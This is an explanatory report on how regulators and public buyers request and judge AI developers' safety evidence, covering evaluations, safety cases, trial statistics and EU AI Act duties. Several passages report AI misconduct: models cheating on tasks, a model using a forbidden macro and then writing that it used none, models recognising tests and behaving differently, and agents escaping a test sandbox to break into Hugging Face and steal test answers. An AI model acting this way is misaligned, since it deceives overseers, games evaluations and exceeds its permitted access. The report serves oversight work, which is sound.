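# How regulators and public buyers obtain and use safety evidence from AI developers

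## What safety evidence is, who holds it and who asks for it

Safety evidence consists of test results, risk assessments, incident reports and monitoring records that bear on whether an AI model or system is safe enough for a stated use. A system is a model, meaning the trained program, together with the interface, tools and filters through which people use it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable models, called frontier models. These developers produce most of the safety evidence and decide how much of it outsiders see.

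*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, gives three practical reasons why governments want safety evidence. It helps them do due diligence when they buy AI, design better policy, and target enforcement better when staff are limited.

### The kinds of evidence

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score at the end. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model and adapt their attacks as they go. A model that performs a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. This is because results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and weak effort makes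 a model look safer than it is. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to guide. The report also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further to sound warm. These models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores were close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer who saw only the scores could not have told them apart.

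A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and many of their rules require the developer to add a given safeguard if a model reaches a given capability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, Meta would withhold a model at its "high" level and stop development at "critical", while OpenAI would halt development at "critical" until its safeguards met a set standard. A framework gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but it is not evidence that the company has followed it. Thresholds and testing schedules also differ between developers. Outsiders have no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision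 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting its tests and safeguards. They can be frank in these cards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in the card for o3 and o4-mini that several biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But the developer chooses which tests to include, and readers may mistake the card for an assurance of safety. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want cards to state how long outside testers had, how much access they were given, who paid them and what they were free to disclose. Disclosure was patchy in the latest index available for the California report. In that 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures against them.

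Risk assessments combine test results with a judgement about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how far safeguards reduce it. Some take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Writing the argument down lets others challenge it, but doesn't make it more precise than the science allows. Computer scientists cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Assessments often leave the level of risk uncertain. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Outsiders may also receive an assessment's conclusions without the data behind them. California's law on frontier models requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their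 own models internally, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the underlying evaluation data can stay with the company.

Incident reports describe events in which a system caused harm. Broader schemes also cover near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. These reports are a good check on evaluations because they come from conditions that no tester thought to simulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, risks it describes as hypothetical a year earlier. Incident reports cannot show how often such events happen, since nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unreported. A developer with few reported incidents may therefore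 have a safe product or may not be looking for problems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined it for *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses.

Monitoring records are the logs, alerts and usage statistics that build up while people use a system. They come closest to showing how a model behaves in practice. One study in a medical setting, cited by Bengio and colleagues, covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. But logs hold only what the developer recorded and has not deleted, and access to them is limited because they are full of other people's private conversations. In the New York Times' lawsuit against Microsoft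 and OpenAI, which began in 2023, the parties have argued over users' privacy and over which records OpenAI must keep. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) analyses this case among others.

### Why developers know more than governments

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns models that the public has never seen. When a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors write about it. Internal use produces no such public evidence, and Kwon and Casper argue that regulators therefore cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Internal use can also be riskier, because employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models run code or start training other models.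 By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

Kwon and Casper call the regulator's position circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Nothing comparable exists for AI, though *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests an initial list of disclosures for developers, covering the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs them.

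Developers' second advantage is their logs, which matter more because a developer may update or retire the version of a model that misbehaved, and investigators then cannot run it again. A third advantage is computing power. The cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so universities and ministries are unlikely to repeat one to check a claim about it.

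*Trust but Verify* is a small example of how AI developers and government draw on the same group of people. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under the state's law. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs technical competence before it can use safety reports, as well as information security, independence, and the legal authority and resources to respond.

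Courts have had longer than regulators to see how such a gap affects what can be proved. TrueAllele is a proprietary program for analysing DNA evidence. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to its source code, and in 21 of them the court declined to order disclosure. In one Californian case the judges thought published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett*, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in its favour. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose code contained a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and that the documentation did not reveal. This design choice was known only because an earlier court had ordered the release of FST's code.

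Cen and colleagues call this the privatization of proof, meaning that a company can demand a justification for access that outsiders could give only if they already had access. As a partial remedy, they propose substituting one kind of access for another. Someone who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn nearly as much from the right to query it, enough computing power and the relevant user logs. A regulator that is refused one kind of access can therefore ask for another.

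Developers have reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets, users' privacy and the risk of giving attackers a list of weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the conflict between secrecy and disclosure is smaller than it looks at this stage. Competitors already know some of the information, companies already produce much of it for their own purposes, and a government with good security can receive the sensitive part in confidence. This reply is convincing for test results and safety procedures, but weaker for training data and detailed usage records, where they concede that privacy could be a real obstacle.

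### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

AI changes quickly and evidence about it arrives slowly, so policymakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed to serious harm if they act too late. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes the same problem. Policymakers have often acted too late on other technologies. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not make belts compulsory in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think that pace would be too slow for AI.

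The California report proposes starting with rules that mainly produce evidence, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Government trusts developers to know their technology best and to manage its risks, but requires them to disclose what they do. It also has others check, through outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events. The case for checking rests partly on the history of other industries. Oil companies did not fully share their internal research on climate risk with policymakers or the public, and tobacco companies suppressed independent research. The report avoids attributing the same motives to AI companies.

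California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires AI developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois followed with similar requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, finds an emerging consensus on this approach across the three states and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

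This is a sensible response to the dilemma, because a badly drafted reporting rule is easier to undo than a badly drafted technical standard. But it depends on verification, the second half of the slogan. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law. Without one, the state mostly receives the developer's own account in a more regular form. The evidence may also arrive only after the harm has happened.

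### Three sources of leverage

A government that wants evidence can rely on a legal duty, a voluntary agreement or a contract.

A legal duty binds every developer that the law covers, willing or not. The authority can demand what the law lists, such as a framework, a risk summary or an incident report by a deadline, and a developer that refuses breaks the law and risks a penalty. The usual weakness is that the list omits something the authority needs, or that the authority doesn't know which developer to ask. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request code, data and even model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Kwon and Casper observe that officials would already have to know which company to investigate.

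Voluntary agreements are quicker to make and can cover anything the developer will accept. In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House, and in early December they agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that backs out faces embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly government, but no penalty under the accord. Companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, have no obligations under it.

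The terms of a voluntary arrangement may be secret, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept to them. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

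Before signing a contract, a public buyer can ask for any evidence, and a seller that refuses may lose the sale. After signing, the buyer can insist only on what the contract promises. If the seller withholds that evidence, the buyer can use the remedies it negotiated, such as withholding payment or ending the contract. A clause requiring evidence matters even more when the buyer has gone through a reseller or ends up in court. Cen and colleagues note that the developer of a purchased system is often not a party to the lawsuit, and the law protects non-parties more strongly against demands for access. A large developer may also refuse to negotiate with a small buyer at all.

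The main bodies that ask are these:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and receives confidential safety reports from developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government.
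- Cal OES receives incident reports from developers under California's law.
- Procurement agencies buy or license AI systems for public bodies and write the terms.

By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still useful for its earlier work. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. Kolt and colleagues include independence among the qualities they look for in a recipient of safety reports, and developers that share test results voluntarily have reason to care who reads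 them.

### The order of the work

Whichever source of leverage it has, an authority or buyer goes through the same steps:

1. Specify: decide which use or risk is at issue, and which evidence would change the decision.
2. Obtain: request that evidence under the law, agreement or contract that applies, including the model version and test conditions behind each result.
3. Check: compare the developer's claims with independent tests, logs, incident reports and the accounts of staff.
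4. Decide: approve, restrict, refuse or ask for more, and settle in advance what new evidence would reopen the question.

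## Deciding what evidence to ask for

An authority or buyer usually starts with a worry, for example that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon. If it asks only about that worry, the developer can respond with almost anything, including a very long system card. It gets a more useful answer if it first writes down the claim it would have to believe before approving or buying the model, then asks for evidence for and against that claim.

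The claim "this model does not give a novice material help with making a biological weapon" is too vague to test, because "novice" and "material help" could mean many things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the model ability that would make the difference. Its sample text describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to synthesise one of the agents that the US government controls most strictly. The text assumes that a lack of specialised laboratory technique stops most such groups. The worrying ability is therefore giving PhD-level advice on laboratory problems in a form that a novice can follow, which testers can measure.

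The authority should also decide in advance which result would change its mind, because a developer that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pick one that the model passes. In the sample text, the developer registers before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

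### The contents of a request

For the claim about novices, an authority could ask the developer for:

1. the exact version of the model it tested, and how that version differs from the one in use
2. the safeguards that were active during the test
3. the effort testers put into elicitation, including prompts, tools, extra training and time
4. the number of different tasks, and how often the model attempted each
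5. the scoring method, and who or what applied it
6. the results of a comparison group, such as novices working with only a search engine
7. the uncertainty around each result
8. any tests, failures or results it left out, and the reason
9. access to the raw transcripts, meaning the full record of what the model received and produced

McCaslin and colleagues cover much of this in 28 criteria, which they refined with help from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They ask for a sample question and answer from each test rather than full transcripts. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet all of them while describing a bad test.

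The question about safeguards matters because the claim can be true either because the model is unable to help or because filters and refusals stop it from helping. To find out whether it is unable, testers have to switch the safeguards off and try hard to get the model to help. If they test only the protected model, it will look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. To find out whether the safeguards hold, testers have to leave them on and attack them. An authority that copies its request from a general guide may miss this second kind of test. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations but leaves out red-teaming of safeguards and tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The request therefore has to ask explicitly for safeguard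 red-teaming and agent tests.

Small changes in scoring can make results incomparable. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, into a test with open-ended answers. This made it harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know of the change would have compared the score with scores on the multiple-choice version. A model used as a grader may give higher scores to models from its own family, so the authority should ask how often the automated grader agreed with human experts. It should also ask who was in any human comparison group, because developers have reported scores "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were.

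Developers sometimes admit to leaving results out. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative because it had often remarked that it was being tested. Regulators and buyers should ask directly whether any tests or results have been left out, because they would have no way to notice an omission that a developer didn't disclose.

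Transcripts are the most demanding item on the list, and reading them can overturn a score. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Anthropic's researchers found a subtler case in a training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script saying it had used none. A careless grader could pass both pieces of work, but someone reading the transcripts would see what the models had done.

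An authority will have to assemble a request for evidence from several sources. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out general principles for developers, government agencies and independent testers.

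### Safety cases and lists of scores

A developer can reply with a list of benchmark scores or with a safety case. To write a safety case, the developer divides the main claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and explains why the evidence is good enough. If the developer argues that the model cannot help novices, it has to show that the test covers the skills novices lack, that testers brought out the model's full ability, and that the tested version is at least as capable as the one on sale. If it argues instead that safeguards prevent the model from helping, it has to show that filters catch the dangerous requests, that skilled attackers failed to get past them in a realistic amount of time, and that staff would notice and respond if someone succeeded. A low score on a laboratory benchmark supports one step of the first argument but gives almost no support to the second.

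Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue, at deployment, that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and a successful test flight is only part of the argument for their safety. An authority can act on this criticism by asking what the developer did during training to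 keep a dangerous ability out of the model, as well as what the final tests found.

Some safety cases also present evidence without explaining how it establishes the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework that does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A long document with this flaw can be worse than a short table because it looks more thorough.

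Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Engineers similarly complain about "paper safety", documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but a safety case author whose employer wants to release the model still has a reason to argue that it is safe.

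Scores are easy to produce, a buyer can compare them across developers, and an outsider with access to the model can often repeat the test. But readers must work out for themselves what the scores imply about safety, and few buyers have the staff for that. It is sensible to ask for a short safety case on the one claim that matters, with the scores attached as evidence. The request should also ask what finding would overturn the conclusion and whether anyone involved seriously disagreed with it. Both questions come from the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, and they are useful because a developer that has written only a sales document will struggle to answer them.

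### What a clean test can support

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no harmful answers in 300 trials. The true failure rate may be zero, or low enough that 300 trials could miss it. Let *p* be the chance that one trial produces a harmful answer. Assume that *p* is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds in another. The chance that one trial produces no harmful answer is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* trials all produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

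To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

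What the bound means in practice depends on how many requests of this kind the model receives. The table assumes 50,000 a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | up to 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | up to 5 |

A system card could report "0% harmful answers" in every row of its results table because the developer ran too few trials to detect rare failures. The authority therefore needs to know how many trials were run, and it should decide how many to require based on the failure rate it can tolerate. A tax office may accept a few hundred rude replies a day from its helpline chatbot, but no government would accept a few hundred answers that give useful steps towards a weapon, so tests for weapons help need far more trials.

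The bound rises quickly when failures appear. With one failure it is about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. A developer free to repeat the test can avoid reporting a higher bound by rerunning it until no failures occur, so the request should fix the number of trials in advance and ask about every run. It should also ask explicitly for the uncertainty, since common ways of analysing benchmarks can fail to quantify it accurately, according to NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation.

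### Why real tests support less

The calculation assumes independent trials, but real test sets contain many near-copies. A tester may write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times to get 300 trials. If the rewordings of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the test really contains 30 trials and the upper bound is about 10%. Anthropic gave such repetition as one reason for distrusting the Haiku 4.5 results, because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. In the worst case, a run without failures on three scenarios leaves an upper bound of 63%. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/*n* shortcut fails for numbers this small.) Most tests fall somewhere between fully independent trials and pure repetition. A run without failures can't show where, because there are no failures to check for clustering. An authority should ask for the number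 of distinct scenarios as well as the total number of trials.

The 1% bound applies to ordinary users whose requests resemble the test set. It does not apply to attackers, who keep trying until something works and can then repeat it or share it. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker should do better by learning from each refusal. To assess the risk of determined misuse, the authority needs red-teaming results that include how long the attackers worked, what access they had and whether they found a method that works repeatedly.

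The third problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gathered 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use for *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They asked 12 models which kind each transcript was and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

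This experiment shows what models can do when asked, but they might not think about testing otherwise, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of unprompted suspicion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained a copy of a model to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of them. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. In a control set of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The translations sometimes invent details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in one. Even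 so, a developer that only searches its transcripts for remarks about testing will miss a good deal of test awareness.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, models that remarked on being tested got inflated safety scores, according to a summary by Bharadwaj. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found such remarks had little effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), by Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, may explain part of the disagreement. They held 5,000 neurons associated with these remarks at their ordinary level of activity. This reduced the share of answers containing such a remark from between 12.6%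 and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, but the missing remarks accounted for only 4–10% of that fall. About half of it occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. So if a model becomes less careful when researchers suppress its test awareness, the intervention may have directly weakened its caution.

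Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. The results of a test that a model recognises may therefore be wrong in either direction, and nobody has a formula for correcting them.

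An authority can still ask for evidence about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report a test-awareness score beside each safety result, and their method needs only the ability to query the model. The developer can also rewrite its tests to look more like real use and report both sets of results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for eleven evaluations, signs of awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The request should also allow for an inconclusive answer, which can be more useful to a decision-maker than a reassuring number. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the test.

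### Requests tied to a release and periodic requests

An authority can ask for evidence when a developer releases a model, or it can ask at regular intervals about everything the developer trains and uses. Asking at release suits a decision about one product, because the evidence concerns a named version, the developer has a reason to answer promptly, and a buyer can match the evidence to the acceptance tests in its contract.

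But a developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with the safety filters for cyber activity switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena call this the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public. A request for evidence that applied only at release would have produced nothing about the unreleased model until OpenAI released it.

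Periodic requests can cover the models a developer's staff use internally, provided they include questions about them. The developer should list these models, say which safeguards are turned off and for whom, and report what its monitoring has found since the last report. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, so that officials know about a powerful model before anyone uses it.

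Requiring reports on fixed dates also removes some of the pressure on developers to rush their assessments before a launch, as METR has argued and Arnold and Llerena agree. Regular reports give developers an occasion to revise a judgement even when no new model is involved. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low" instead of "very low". It referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

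Periodic reports can come too late, since a model released the day after a quarterly report could be in public use for three months before the authority reads about it. A developer may also have little to report because it did little testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only the risk assessments they choose to carry out, they gain by carrying out fewer. The request should therefore require a minimum set of tests for every model above some level of capability, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

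A regulator does best to combine the two approaches by asking for a regular report on all models and a short update before each release that covers only what has changed. Severe incidents need a separate notice, because the regulator should hear about them before the next report or update is due. A public buyer has less standing to ask about models it isn't buying, but it can reasonably ask for new evidence whenever the developer changes the model behind the service, which may happen several times during one contract.

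### Cost, confidentiality and dangerous detail

Developers can answer many of the questions with little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, since a developer that ran a proper test already knows which version it used and how it scored the answers. Large numbers of trials take much more work. Generating 30,000 answers may be easy, but someone has to grade them. In the sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, expert graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that pace, 30,000 answers would take one expert 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and the sample text has three experts grade each answer.

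Automated grading cuts this cost but weakens the result. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers and flags none in 300, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 1.25% instead of 1%. Human experts can check a random sample to estimate how many harmful answers the grader misses. An authority can also save money by keeping the largest tests for the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong. For example, a town library buying a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours does not need to commission its own study of biological weapons.

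Confidentiality limits who should receive the answers more than it limits what officials can ask. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only governments should see details of training and commercial plans, while information about risks and safeguards should also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own information. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer isn't punished for discovering a problem. Officials could use these reports to spot trends, but not to make a decision about a particular model, because they couldn't tell which company has the problem.

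The hardest limit on what evidence to ask for is that some of it is dangerous to share. The best evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon may be the answers in which it does so. McCaslin and colleagues accept redaction, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task was. In their sample question, the pathogen and the genetic changes are redacted, but readers can see that the answer required a step-by-step laboratory protocol and where the question ranked for difficulty. For anything more sensitive, they propose that the developer give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Most public buyers should prefer the statement to the transcripts, because they could not interpret the transcripts or store them safely. They should also ask what the independent body saw, because a statement based only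 on the developer's summary would give them little new information.

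## How the European Union demands evidence from model developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU for withholding evidence, wherever they have their headquarters. In most other places, a developer can decline to answer a safety question and lose little more than goodwill.

This power comes from the AI Act, an EU law of 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers. "Providers", the Act's word for developers, have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these rules to 2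 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Notification and the standing duties

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (large-scale harm across the EU) if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the AI Office should hear about a model before it is finished. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that its provider has not reported. But providers count the operations themselves, and the duty to notify applies only to models meant for the EU market.

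Article 53 requires the provider of every general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it current, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation matters most for safety, because for a model with systemic risk it must include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. The provider doesn't have to publish the documentation, and the AI Office gets it only on request.

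Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which became important when the first serious cases happened during testing.

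Article 55 states these duties broadly, without setting a minimum number of trials or a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A provider could run a few hundred trials, find no failures and say that it had evaluated the model.

### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs this chapter writes a safety framework for the whole company and then a confidential Model Report for each model.

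The Model Report must describe the model, how the company trained it, which versions exist and how people use it, including to develop or oversee other models. It must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed and what would invalidate that reasoning. This explanation is close to a safety case. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

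The report must give the evaluation results and their uncertainty, and describe the testers' access and resources. The company attaches any reports by outside evaluators, or explains why it used none. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an official what a test was like and whether the grading made sense, but they reveal almost nothing about rare failures. If all five were harmless, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so for any important test.

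| Event | What the signatory owes the AI Office |
|---|---|
| The model goes on the EU market | The Model Report, by that date |
| The company needs more time and is acting in good faith | An interim report on the date, and the full one up to 15 business days later |
| A planned change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | A new assessment and an updated report, finished before the change reaches the market |
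| Six months pass, for one of the company's most capable models | An updated report, with some exceptions |
| The company completes an update | The updated report, within five business days |

The six-monthly update can catch problems between releases. The timetable's main weakness is that developers can submit the first report on the day they release the model. The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, so it may start reading the report when millions of people are already using the product. Companies don't need to submit a Model Report for a model they use only internally. Outsiders see at most a summary, which signatories publish only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

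### Who signed, and what changes for those that did not

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft also signed. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign.

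Meta still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, but it must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, while signatories get "increased trust". The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

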